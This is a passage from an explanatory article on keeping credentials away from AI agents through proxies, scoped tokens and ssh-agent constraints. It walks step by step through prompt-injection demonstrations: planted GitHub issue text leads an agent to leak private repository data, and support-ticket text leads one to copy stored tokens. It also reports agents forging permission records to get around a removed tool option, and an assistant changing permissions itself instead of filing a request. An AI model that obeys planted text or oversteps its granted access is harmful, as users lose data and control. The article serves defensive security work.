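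To enforce such a rule, ssh-agent has to pick out and interpret the fields in the data it signs. The data for a login already included the user name and an identifier for the connection, but nothing that identified the server. So the OpenSSH developers changed the login request to include the server's host key, which is the public key that identifies the server. They also added a message that the user's SSH program sends when it connects to ssh-agent. This message contains the host key, the connection's identifier, and the server's signature over that identifier. When a signing request arrives, ssh-agent extracts the identifier, user name and host key from the data, compares them with what it has recorded, and signs only if the route and destination are allowed.

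An earlier design used only the separate message and left the login request unchanged. An attacker who held the host key of one permitted server could sign a message about a connection that really led to a different server. Including the host key in the signed data prevents this by tying the signature to the intended server. A check on an AI agent's requests can fail in the same way if it relies on a description of the request, because the description may not match what the service receives.

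The developers also considered having each server along the route sign the messages it forwarded. They rejected this partly because it risked creating "an exposed hostkey signing oracle", which an attacker might use to get signatures made with the server's own key.

A constrained key works only for logins, because ssh-agent has to parse the data it signs, and only login data has a known format containing all the information it needs. Programmers also use SSH keys to sign changes to code, but that data doesn't name a destination, so ssh-agent has nothing to compare with the list. Hartman's proxy has the same problem with every API whose format it can't parse.

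### What the constraints leave open

An attacker who controls host A can still use the key for any login the user has allowed through A. The attacker can also relay this access to other machines, which may request signatures as if they were A. ssh-agent can't tell whether a message about a connection is fresh, so an attacker on the route can replay old messages to make the route look longer than it is, but can't fake the final destination. Edge considers the hijacking of permitted logins the biggest caveat. Damien Miller suggests thinking of each constraint as delegating a key to a host, and calls the delegation "only slightly more trustworthy than the delegate is".

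The constraints also don't limit what happens after a login. Once the attacker is logged in to C as medea, they can run any command that medea can, and ssh-agent has no further part in the session. In effect, the change gave ssh-agent a list of permitted destinations and accounts. A credential-injecting proxy with a host pattern already limits destinations in a similar way, but it can also restrict what happens after the login because it handles every later request.

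When software doesn't support OpenSSH's constraints, the user loses some convenience but doesn't get an unrestricted key by accident. Adding a constrained key to an older version of ssh-agent fails, and ssh-agent refuses to sign a login request on a forwarded connection if the request lacks the server's host key.

A bug in a widely used library for the Go programming language removed this protection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-39832* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the library left the destination constraints out of the message when a program used it to add a constrained key to a remote ssh-agent. Anyone with access on the remote host could then use the key without restriction. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. OpenSSH requires an ssh-agent to reject constraints it doesn't support, but that rule couldn't help because the agent never received the constraints.

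The corrected library sends all constraints, according to Corgea's *Invoking agent constraints dropped when forwarding keys in golang.org/x/crypto/ssh/agent*. The library's in-memory key store also used to ignore constraints it didn't support, and now rejects keys that have them. Before the fix, a user could add a key with constraints, see no error, and log in to every permitted host as usual. The user would have discovered that the constraints were missing only by trying a forbidden login.

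## What hiding the value achieves, and what it depends on

An attacker who can only send requests through a proxy is worse off than one who has a copy of the token. The copy works from any computer for as long as the service accepts it. Access through the proxy lasts only while the attacker controls the agent and the proxy accepts the agent's requests, and the company can watch every request. How much this helps depends on the harm the company fears and on whether the token stays hidden.

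### Fewer copies to steal

Agents often run other people's code, including skills, which are packages that extend an agent with written instructions for the model and scripts it can run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer, where a skill can read environment variables and credential files without anyone approving access to a particular credential. Developers usually share skills through code repositories or community registries that don't systematically check how a skill handles credentials. If the agent's environment holds only placeholders, a malicious skill can't find a credential there that works elsewhere.

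Hiding the token also prevents accidental leaks, because an agent that has only a placeholder can't copy the real token into a file or commit. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that opens a project's secrets file just to look up a key's name, after which the live key can end up in a test file or a commit. Docker cites GitGuardian's estimate that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. Both companies sell products in this area, and the comparison doesn't show that the agents caused the leaks.

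Before the healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* had proxies, an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, in project folders, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Moving the keys into a companion program removed them from the agents' own containers, so they could no longer leak from there.

### Browser applications and their backends

Web developers face a similar choice about where to keep tokens. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, which it sends with each request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

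An application that runs in a browser is a risky place to keep either. An attacker may get malicious JavaScript into the application through a third-party script or through user input that the page fails to sanitize. That code then has the same privileges as the application's own.

In *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, Parecki, De Ryck and Waite compare three designs with this attacker in mind. The IETF published the guidance as RFC 10017 in August 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *BCP 212, RFC 10017 on OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (2026).

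In the most secure design, called a Backend for Frontend, a server belonging to the application obtains and keeps the tokens. The browser has only a cookie, a small value that it stores and automatically sends back to the server. Code in the page can't read this cookie. When the application needs data from another service, it sends a request to its own server, which uses the cookie to find the user's access token, replaces the cookie with the token and forwards the request. The response comes back through the server. In effect, the server is a credential-injecting proxy and the cookie serves as a placeholder.

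The second design is a compromise in which the server keeps the refresh token but gives the access token to the browser. In the third, the browser handles everything itself. Parecki and colleagues strongly recommend the first design for business applications and any others that handle sensitive or personal data.

### Three harms, from worst to least

Parecki and colleagues consider a stolen refresh token the worst outcome. The thief can exchange it for access tokens and impersonate the application until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, which can take hours or days. They rank a stolen access token second. It usually lasts minutes to hours, but during that time the thief can send any request to any service that accepts it.

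In one example, an access token lasts 10 minutes and a refresh token lasts 8 hours. Each exchange produces a new refresh token that expires at the same time as the first. A thief who steals the access token as soon as it is issued can use it for 10 minutes, while one who steals the refresh token may have access for 8 hours. Both can continue after the user closes the browser.

Parecki and colleagues rank client hijacking last. In this attack, malicious code sends requests through the application running in the user's browser, without taking a token. The browser or the backend attaches whatever credential the service requires. The malicious code stops when the user closes the page.

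A hijacker also has to work within the restrictions on the application. Parecki and colleagues give the example of a server at admin.example.org that rejects browser requests from an application at web.example.org. Malicious code inside the application is bound by this rule, but a thief with the token can ignore it, because only browsers enforce it. If the application uses a backend, the backend can also refuse to forward certain requests.

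The backend also sees every request and response, so Parecki and colleagues call it the ideal place to detect unusual behaviour or limit the rate of requests. TomTom's *Hardening your proxy*, written for developers who put a proxy in front of the company's map services, says that a rate limit is what caps the developer's bill if someone abuses the proxy. But it recommends a generous limit, because loading one map takes tens of requests. In the coding example, a limit of 60 requests a minute might suit normal work, yet the agent could delete all 40 repositories within a minute. A rate limit is better at slowing the copying of a large database than at stopping a few destructive requests.

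Hiding the tokens can't stop client hijacking. The malicious code runs in the same place as the application, with the same access, so its requests can't be told apart from legitimate ones. Parecki and colleagues warn that if the application relies on another program to attach the token, "this external component will also augment the attacker's request." They conclude that developers can prevent hijacking only by keeping malicious code from running.

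### Whether the difference matters

Some developers doubt that stealing a token is any worse than hijacking the application. In a 2023 exchange on the OAuth working group's mailing list, one argued that once malicious code is running, it doesn't matter whether the code uses a stored token or calls through the backend, because the damage is done either way. He thought developers could restrict what an application can reach without moving its tokens to a server.

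Someone who helped write the guidance replied that the two attacks differ in duration and reach. A thief with a refresh token has long-term access, while a hijacker can act only while the user's browser is online. A stolen access token also works with every service that accepts it, while a hijacker can do only what the application allows. He added that a thief who can send the token directly to the service bypasses any restrictions in the backend.

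Hiding the token doesn't protect against attacks that need only one request. If planted text gets the coding agent to delete a repository, the company loses it whether or not the agent ever saw the token. Hiding the token helps against attacks that take time or reach beyond the application, because a thief with a copied token can download all 40 repositories slowly from another country, then return next week for whatever the developers have added. A company that mostly fears data theft therefore gains more from hiding the token than one that mostly fears deletion.

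### From browsers to agents

An agent behind a credential-injecting proxy is in much the same position as a browser application with a backend, with planted text taking the place of malicious code. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (2026), Ubl and Arora reach the same conclusion about agents that Parecki and colleagues reach about browsers. They write that the proxy stops anyone from copying secrets out and reusing them elsewhere, but that code written by the agent can still make unexpected calls with those secrets while the system is running. Their article appears on the site of Vercel, which sells such a proxy.

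The analogy is weakest on duration. A browser session usually ends when a person closes a page, but an unattended agent may run for days. If planted text misleads an agent that runs for three days, the attacker may have 72 hours of access, nine times the life of the refresh token in the example above. Ranking hijacking below theft because it ends sooner makes little sense for such an agent, although the attacker still has to go through the proxy. Long runs are risky even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

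An administrator can end the session by withdrawing the agent's access to the proxy when its task is finished. Short-lived credentials have a similar effect at the service, which stops accepting them once they expire. Either way, someone has to decide how long the task should take.

Agents also differ from browser applications in how attackers gain control. Malicious code in a browser reliably does what its author wrote, whereas a model may ignore planted text. But web developers have better ways to keep attackers out, because they can specify which scripts the browser may run and it will refuse the rest. There is no equally dependable way to restrict which instructions a model follows.

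Keeping a token from an agent also depends on where the proxy runs. A browser application's backend runs on a separate server, but some agent proxies run on the same computer as the agent, under the same user account. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, includes such a proxy. Its developers warn in the documentation that a determined agent could start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and get the secrets from wherever the proxy gets them. They recommend a sandbox, container or virtual machine for real isolation.

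### Corvic's test

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's proxy, Security Vault, mainly to see whether a token stays hidden in practice. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. Security Vault stores each credential in a "connector", a record that also contains the service's host and instructions for attaching the credential. The researchers ran a fixed list of probes from inside the product's sandbox and wrote down the expected result of each one beforehand.

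The first experiment used a connector for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service, and the second used one for GitHub. In some probes, the researchers looked for the credentials inside the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a token, and none of the 12 common credential file locations they checked existed. A request to GitHub had no Authorization header when they inspected it inside the sandbox, so the proxy must have added the token after the request left.

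The researchers also tested whether the token was sent anywhere it shouldn't be. They called three public services that repeat back whatever request they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's API rejected a call for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached. The sandbox also couldn't reach the internal addresses where cloud computers often obtain their own credentials.

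All 16 probes gave the expected result. A call to the Federal Reserve service failed because a key was in the wrong part of the request, but this doesn't count against the total because the researchers scored whether connectors work separately from whether they are secure. They describe the failure as secure because nothing leaked. Still, it weakens the first experiment a little. Without a successful call, that experiment can't show that the proxy was attaching the credential at all, so the credential's absence from other services' replies is less informative. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the token worked at one host and didn't appear in replies from the others.

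Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often a token would leak, and Kenney and colleagues did not repeat them to see whether the results varied. They tested a working login with only one connector. They didn't test redirects, in which a server sends the caller to another address, or what happens if an attacker takes over a permitted service. They also didn't check how Corvic encrypts and stores the tokens, which matters because a vault holds many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected unauthorized access to its users' stored secrets in 2024 and advised them to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't show that attackers took or used every secret.

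The researchers' risk scores, which multiply likelihood by impact, cover eight threats before and after adding the vault.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Theft by sending the credential to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has more privileges than it needs | 20 | 15 |
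| Someone reuses a long-lived token elsewhere | 20 | 8 |
| Credential leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores rank threats without measuring the distance between them, so a rating of 20 doesn't mean a threat is five times as dangerous as one rated 4. The scores are Kenney and colleagues' judgments of their own employer's product, not results from the experiments. No probe tested prompt injection, for example, so the drop from 25 to 12 is an estimate. They suggest running an established set of injection attacks against the product to measure the remaining risk.

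The pattern still makes sense, since the largest drops are for threats in which someone obtains the credential. The score for excessive privileges falls only from 20 to 15. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, so this change most likely reflects one rating falling from 4 to 3. By Kenney and colleagues' own figures, prompt injection fell by 13 points and misconfiguration by only 3, so their statement that excessive privileges and prompt injection "move least" isn't quite right. But those two threats do have the highest scores after the change, and in both cases the agent can do harm without learning the token.

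### How use can turn into possession

Even the token's secrecy depends on limiting what the agent may request. A proxy that carries out every request the agent makes may send the token to the wrong host, return a response that contains it, or let the agent obtain a new credential. The attacker then has a credential that works without the proxy, and the company loses most of the benefit of hiding the token.

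### The wrong host

The hosting company Fly.io built a proxy called Tokenizer so that its main web application could use secrets without reading them. *Tokenized Tokens*, a post on the company's site, explains that an attacker who took over the application could still ask the proxy to send a secret to a server the attacker controlled. The project's page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, adds that a harmless service could also expose the secret if it repeated the request back to the sender. To address this, Fly.io let developers tie each secret to a list of permitted hosts.

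Parecki and colleagues require a similar check for browser backends, which must keep an explicit list of approved services and check each request's destination before forwarding it. In their example, when the backend receives a request at its own address for creating orders, it can forward that request only to one fixed address at the order service. If the backend works out the destination from part of the request, it must check the result strictly. A proxy that administrators can reconfigure must allow only the hosts and paths they have explicitly permitted. Parecki and colleagues also suggest restricting the HTTP methods for each address, which partly limits what a request can do.

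The proxy also has to check that it has reached the right server. Varlock's proxy checks the destination's encryption certificate against public certificate authorities before it inserts a secret, and refuses to insert one into an unencrypted connection. If a proxy follows redirects on the agent's behalf, it needs to repeat the check for each new address. Otherwise a redirect from a permitted service could send the token to a host that isn't on the list.

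### Services that return the credential

A host list doesn't help if a permitted service includes the credential in its response. TomTom's map service does this in normal use. When a developer's proxy adds a key to a request for a map style, TomTom returns a document containing more web addresses, each with the key in it. TomTom's *Proxying your API calls* warns that if the proxy forwards the document unchanged, the browser receives the key on the map's first request. The map still displays correctly, so the developer may not notice.

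TomTom tells developers to remove the key from every text response before passing the response on. It recommends a simple search for the key's characters, because a program that checks particular fields may miss one. The proxy can skip map images, which avoids holding large files in memory.

Searching responses for the key works well when a known service returns it unaltered, but is less reliable as a general defence. Varlock's proxy also replaces secrets in responses with placeholders, but only in small, uncompressed text, and it misses copies that the service has shortened or encoded differently. Its developers call this "defense-in-depth, not a boundary" and advise users to attach a secret only to requests for hosts they trust not to return it. E2B's *Overview*, which documents a similar feature in a sandbox for AI agents, gives the same advice. Choosing the host carefully is therefore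 the main protection, and searching responses is a backup. Test pages and detailed error messages are especially risky because they may repeat parts of a request.

The proxy's own features can also reveal a secret. GitLab's *Tokenizer vulnerable to client brute-force of token secrets* (2023) describes a flaw in Fly.io's proxy. Authorized callers could abuse an option that controlled how the proxy formatted a secret in a request, and work out the secret's value by repeated guessing. It is safer for an administrator to set the format in advance than to let callers control it.

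### Credentials that create credentials

An agent can also use a hidden credential to get a new one. In the coding example, suppose the permission to change settings includes adding an access key to a repository. A misled agent could add one through the proxy, and the attacker would have a working key without learning the original token. Cutting off the agent at the proxy would not disable the new key, so the company would have to find it and revoke it at the code-hosting service.

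Browser developers ran into this problem when they tried to hide tokens in a Service Worker, a background program in the browser whose memory the page's code can't read. Parecki and colleagues accept that a Service Worker can keep its existing tokens from malicious code, but they advise against relying on it because the malicious code can still get new ones. The user is already logged in, and the server that issues tokens can't tell the attacker's request from the application's. A backend prevents this because getting a token also requires the backend's own credential, which never enters the browser.

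One defence is to intercept new tokens before they reach the agent. Docker's sandboxes do this by default when an agent logs in to a service through OAuth. A proxy keeps the real token on the user's computer and gives the agent a stand-in value. A developer can turn this off so that the agent receives the real response, but Docker warns that this reduces the isolation of credentials.

Intercepting a new token is harder than removing a known one. The proxy can search a response for a key it already holds, but it has no copy of a new token to search for, so it has to detect from the request or the response format that the service has issued a credential. This is manageable for a standard OAuth login. But a large service may have many other operations that create keys, invite users or grant access to another account, and the proxy would have to recognise all of them. It is more dependable to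 give the proxy a token that the service won't accept for creating credentials.

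## Misuse by agents that never held the credential

In 2025, two security companies showed how planted text could lead an AI agent to misuse credentials held by two MCP servers, one for GitHub and one for the database service Supabase. Neither demonstration had a real victim, but developers were already connecting both servers to their own accounts.

### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected the AI application Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user has a public repository, where anyone can file an issue, and some private ones. For the demonstration, Invariant Labs put a Pacman game in the public repository and fictional personal details in the private ones.

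The MCP server presents the user's credential to GitHub. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent can reach the private repositories too because the server works on the user's account.

1. The attacker files an issue containing instructions in the public repository.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues there.
3. The agent fetches the issues through the server, which brings the attacker's text into the model's context.
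4. The agent follows the instructions and reads the private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository that contains what it found, and the attacker reads it there.

Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub accepted these requests because the user's account was allowed to make all of them. Reading a private repository and opening a pull request are both normal for a developer, and the harm came from doing one after the other. A destination allowlist would not have stopped the leak, since every request went to GitHub and the data left through GitHub's pull request page.

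Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack depends on a user who has chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching, or who approves calls without reading them. Invariant Labs says that many users do the former. The company demonstrated that the attack can work but gives no success rate.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem with a server patch. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported "no obvious fix". Invariant Labs advised people who deploy agents to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own product, Guardrails, that limits an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked step 4. A token that covered only the public repository would also have blocked it. Invariant Labs objects that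 token permissions are often too rigid for useful agents, though it has an interest in selling the alternative.

### A support ticket and a database key

Supabase hosts databases for other companies' applications. Its customers can use row-level security, which is a set of rules inside the database that decide which rows each user may read or change. The security company General Analysis showed how an agent could get private data past these rules. Willison (2025) quotes its account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

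Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* gives the example of a customer support system. Customers can create their own tickets and messages. Support staff can read and answer tickets but can't access sensitive tables. A developer uses the coding application Cursor, whose agent connects to the database through the Supabase MCP server with a role called service_role. The row-level rules don't apply to that role.

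The developer doesn't have to show the agent a key. The configuration in Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants* puts an access token in the MCP server's environment. The agent sends database queries to the server, which runs them.

The attacker, posing as a customer, files a ticket with instructions for the agent to read a table called integration_tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer asks for the latest tickets, the agent reads these instructions and runs one query to select every row of integration_tokens and another to insert the rows into the table of support messages. The attacker refreshes the ticket and sees the tokens.

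The attacker stole credentials stored in the database without ever learning the one the MCP server used to access it. Hiding the credential for a database does not by itself protect the other credentials stored there.

Supabase disputes part of how others described the case. It writes in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. The two descriptions are compatible. Row-level security still applied to the customer, who could not have read the table directly, but it did not apply to the role the agent was using, so it did not block either query.

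Pomerium, which sells a gateway for MCP servers, calls the case an "incident". But Supabase wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. Supabase was describing its own product, and its statement covers only reported leaks.

### What Supabase changed

Some of Supabase's changes were meant to influence the model's behavior. A Supabase engineer said on Hacker News that the company had begun wrapping query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them, and had tested the wrapping on less capable models. The engineer said that the published attacks stopped working afterwards, but warned that prompt injection remained unsolved. By September, Supabase had also experimented with models designed to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures had reduced the risk but not removed it.

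Other changes let developers limit what the agent can request by making the server read-only, restricting it to one project, or turning off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, which Willison describes as removing the attacker's way to get data out. The agent could still have read the tokens, and could have disclosed them if it had another tool for sending messages. Restricting the server to one project would not have helped, because both tables were in the same database.

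Supabase mainly recommends keeping agents away from real customer data, and its documentation tells developers never to connect the MCP server to production data. The September post also announced plans for access tokens with separate permissions for particular tools and data.

### How often models attempt an unauthorized call

Mellafe Zuvic reports a larger measurement from June 2026 that covers 27 models. The planted text presents an unauthorized action as a step the user's task requires. A trial counts against a model if the model issues the unauthorized call or outputs a unique marker string that serves as evidence. The tests ran in a sandbox with destinations that led nowhere, so the figures count attempts, none of which could have caused a breach.

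The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cost-optimized models and 0.189 for 15 flagships, but rates varied widely within each group. Among the cost-optimized models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did and glm-5.2 did in about 9 percent of trials, but some others had high rates.

The wording of the planted text strongly affects how often agents take the dangerous action. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand for the action with text that tied the same action to the user's task. Tying it to the task raised the rate from 28 to 100 percent for glm-4.7 and from 3 to 46 percent for mistral-large. For one model tested in Spanish, the rate fell from 24 to 4 percent. A low rate with one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low with another.

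The gap between the two groups is large, but it has no confidence interval, and the underlying data are in a single author's companion material. Mellafe Zuvic also chose which models to call cost-optimized, judging them suitable for high-volume work. Readers can't tell from the grouping which models companies run.

An attempt is one of three things that have to happen before an attack does harm:

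P(harm) = P(planted text reaches the agent) × P(attempt, if it does) × P(request takes effect, if attempted)

The 27-model test estimates only the middle term, which is how often a model attempts the planted request after reading it. For illustration, if planted text reached one task in 1,000 and every attempted request took effect, about 19 tasks in 100,000 would end in an unauthorized action at the mean rate for flagship models, and about 60 at the mean rate for cost-optimized models. If the software around the model refused every such request, both figures would be zero.

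### What agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that reads the tool call a model writes and runs the matching tool. The application's code holds the credential and the model supplies the values, so the framework is in a similar position to a credential-injecting proxy. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit, each at a fixed version, to see whether they compare the values in each call with a policy before running the tool and refuse the call if the check fails.

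LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all lack such a check by default. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the values have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but LangChain doesn't require these functions to approve it. Developers can also add a step where a person approves each call. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

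To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. When he ran it through LangChain's default code against an imitation payment system, the account changed. The same happened with LlamaIndex, but a policy check that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the paper refused the same call.

"No per-call authorization by default" means that these frameworks don't check the values unless a developer adds a check. Applications built with them may have checks that their developers wrote, and the service may refuse the call anyway. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, did not examine the server that Stripe runs remotely, and does not claim to have found a specific security flaw in any of the products.

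The default is also partly unavoidable. LangChain's maintainers can't know which payout accounts a particular merchant trusts, so they can't ship a useful list. They could make the framework block any call that changes something until the developer supplies a policy, but that would make it harder to get started.

### The same request under different credentials

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured both what a model attempted and what effect the attempt had. In a typical scenario, a user asks a model to summarize a file, but text the model retrieves tells it to delete the file. The test software records the model's next request and sends it to the service four times under different authorization, restoring the original data each time. Since the same request is sent with different credentials, the model can't have supplied any of them.

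One version uses a broad bearer token. The other three allow only the actions and resources that the task needs. The first of these puts the limits in the token, the second combines them with a proof that the sender holds a private key, and the third has a separate policy program decide what to allow.

The experiment tested five small, locally run models on 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After reading planted text, the models made 6,374 valid decisions, in 2,054 of which they chose an action outside the task. With the broad token, 1,649 of those requests took effect, or about 80 percent. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so they shouldn't be counted as requests that a limit on the token would stop. Harmful actions ranged from 8.9 percent of all decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

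No harmful action took effect with any of the three limited versions. Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful if it falls outside a list of permitted actions and resources and the service carries it out. The limited versions block anything outside that same list, so the result confirms only that they worked correctly. The figures for the broad token are more informative.

A Llama 3.2 model took two harmful actions without having read any planted text. It took one before it read the attacker's content and the other in a control run that contained only ordinary content. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but in both, the broad token let the model's own mistakes take effect.

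Hagverdiyev also ran a small test with six tasks from AgentDojo, an established benchmark of prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad authority and in none of 24 with limited authority. The agents completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad authority and 6 of those with limited authority, so the test offers little evidence about how limits affect useful work. The rates in the main experiment are also not estimates of how often attacks succeed in practice, because the models are much smaller than the flagship models and Hagverdiyev wrote the scenarios for the experiment.

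A service can check a caller's rights correctly and still serve a misled agent. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested tools for a system that stores data for many hotels. The agent named a hotel, and the tool verified that the user's credential covered it. Some users manage several hotels, so an agent working on one could ask for another's data and pass the check. Given a plausible pretext, models requested another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it every time.

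Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel's identifier from the tool, so that no call could name a different hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around this by forging the record of which hotels they were allowed to access, which the test let them edit. Removing an option from a tool therefore works only if the agent can't change its permissions elsewhere.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies whether the agent can see the credential. To measure the effect of hiding it, researchers would need to test the same agents on the same tasks and planted texts in three conditions: with the credential in the agent's context, with a proxy that attaches it to any request, and with a proxy that also checks each request. They would record how often the credential leaks, how often an unauthorized request takes effect, and how often the agent finishes the user's task.

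Existing work covers parts of this question. *CredLeakBench* (2026) gives agents a store of invented account information and measures whether deceptive emails get them to submit it to the wrong site, so its agents can always see the secrets. Hagverdiyev compares broad and limited authority when the model does not handle the credential. Kenney and colleagues write that the most valuable extension of their work would be to test injection attacks with a hidden credential. Combining the published figures would not answer the question, because the studies use different models and tasks.

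Hiding the credential would probably reduce leaks much more than it reduces unauthorized requests, but it could also change how agents behave. Infisical recommends placeholders partly because an agent with no visible credential might attempt fewer calls of every kind, including the ones its user wants. An agent that can see the token might write its own requests instead of using the tools it was given.

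The planted text would have to suit each condition. An attacker who knows that the agent has no token will ask it to delete or disclose something instead, so a test limited to requests for the token would make hiding look more effective than it is.

Researchers could compare the two proxies using Hagverdiyev's method of replaying one request, since a check takes place after the model has decided. To compare a visible credential with a hidden one, they would have to run the agent afresh in each condition and average over many runs, because the model reads different text before it decides. If unauthorized requests took effect in 35 percent of runs with a visible credential and 30 percent with a hidden one, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need nearly 1,400 independent runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hagverdiyev ran 1,280 attacked trials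 for each model, so a single researcher using small models could run an experiment of this size.

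## Narrowing the credential itself

The company in the coding example can replace its broad token with one that covers a single repository and allows only reading, pushing and opening pull requests. The code-hosting service then refuses every deletion, even if the proxy forwards the request. In the earlier notation, the company has made R(t) smaller. The limit holds even if the proxy has a bug, the agent bypasses the proxy, or a thief copies the token.

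*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its design principles for secure systems, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, so the company doesn't have to predict which of them will cause its agent to do harm.

The table compares some tokens the company could issue.

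| What the token covers | Pairs the service accepts | Repositories the agent can read | Repositories the agent can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five operations on all 40 repositories | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Read, push and open pull requests on all 40 | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Read all 40, push and open pull requests in one | 42 | 40 | 0 |
| All five operations on one repository | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Read, push and open pull requests in one | 3 | 1 | 0 |

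The last token has only the three pairs the task needs. The token with five pairs is much narrower than the one with 42, but it still lets the agent delete the repository it is supposed to repair.

Besides limiting resources and operations, a token can specify the user it acts for, the service that should accept it, how long it lasts, and the key or machine it must be used with. Each limit stops a different kind of misuse.

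### Resources and operations

In OAuth, an application usually asks for access by listing scopes, which are short strings such as `email` or `profile`. Each service decides what its strings cover. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), an IETF proposed standard published as RFC 9396, describes a more precise method. Lodderstedt and colleagues say scopes work well enough for a request to read someone's profile but can't express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, or to read one directory and write to one file.

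With the newer method, the application sends a structured description of the access it wants. For the coding agent, the description might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "https://code.example/repository-access",
  "locations": ["https://api.code.example/"],
  "identifier": "web-shop",
  "actions": ["read", "push", "open_pull_request"]
}
```

The standard defines these field names, but each service chooses its own values, and the values here are made up. The `type` field determines how the authorization server, which issues tokens, interprets the other fields. Those fields identify the service, the repository and the operations. If the authorization server grants the request, it associates the description with the token, and the code-hosting service has to enforce the limits it describes.

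A single description covers every combination of the values it lists, just as 40 repositories and five operations make 200 pairs. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, an application asks to read and write customers' contacts and photos, which gives it four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it should send two separate descriptions, because a single one would also let it change the contacts.

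The description for the coding agent still allows a push to any branch, including the main one. Services may define extra fields, so a code-hosting service could add one for the branch. If it doesn't, the company has to restrict branches in the service's own settings. The standard requires the authorization server to reject unknown fields, so a developer who adds an unsupported `branch` field will find out that it doesn't work. The flawed Go library for ssh-agent, by contrast, dropped its users' constraints without reporting an error.

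A description can even be narrow enough to cover only a payment of 123.50 euros to one account. A misled agent then can't change the amount or the payee, but it might send the same payment twice unless the service prevents that. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article by product manager Vivek Vuppala in Biometric Update, suggests solving a similar problem with access requests by having the system accept each confirmed request only once. If the agent repeats a request after a time-out, the system returns the original tracking number without creating another request.

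### The user the agent works for

A company may run an agent that serves many employees under one powerful account. Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permission instead of filing a request. If such an assistant uses an administrator's account, the change can succeed, and the log will show the account instead of the employee who asked.

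*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies a way to get a token for one user and one purpose. A program sends the authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a different one, which may be narrower. In the paper's example, a web server receives a token with a user's request and exchanges it for one that is meant for a particular backend service and lasts 60 seconds.

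The new token can identify both the user and, in a field called `act`, the program acting for that user. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, in contrast to impersonation, where the service can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the service can apply the user's own limits and still distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. It could therefore let an employee delete a repository but refuse the same request from the employee's agent.

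Tying a token to a user stops the agent from exceeding that user's rights. An employee who isn't allowed to see colleagues' salaries can't get them by asking an agent limited to the employee's own rights. But an attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads can still direct it to do anything the user is allowed to do. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the server was already using the correct user's account, which could read the private repositories.

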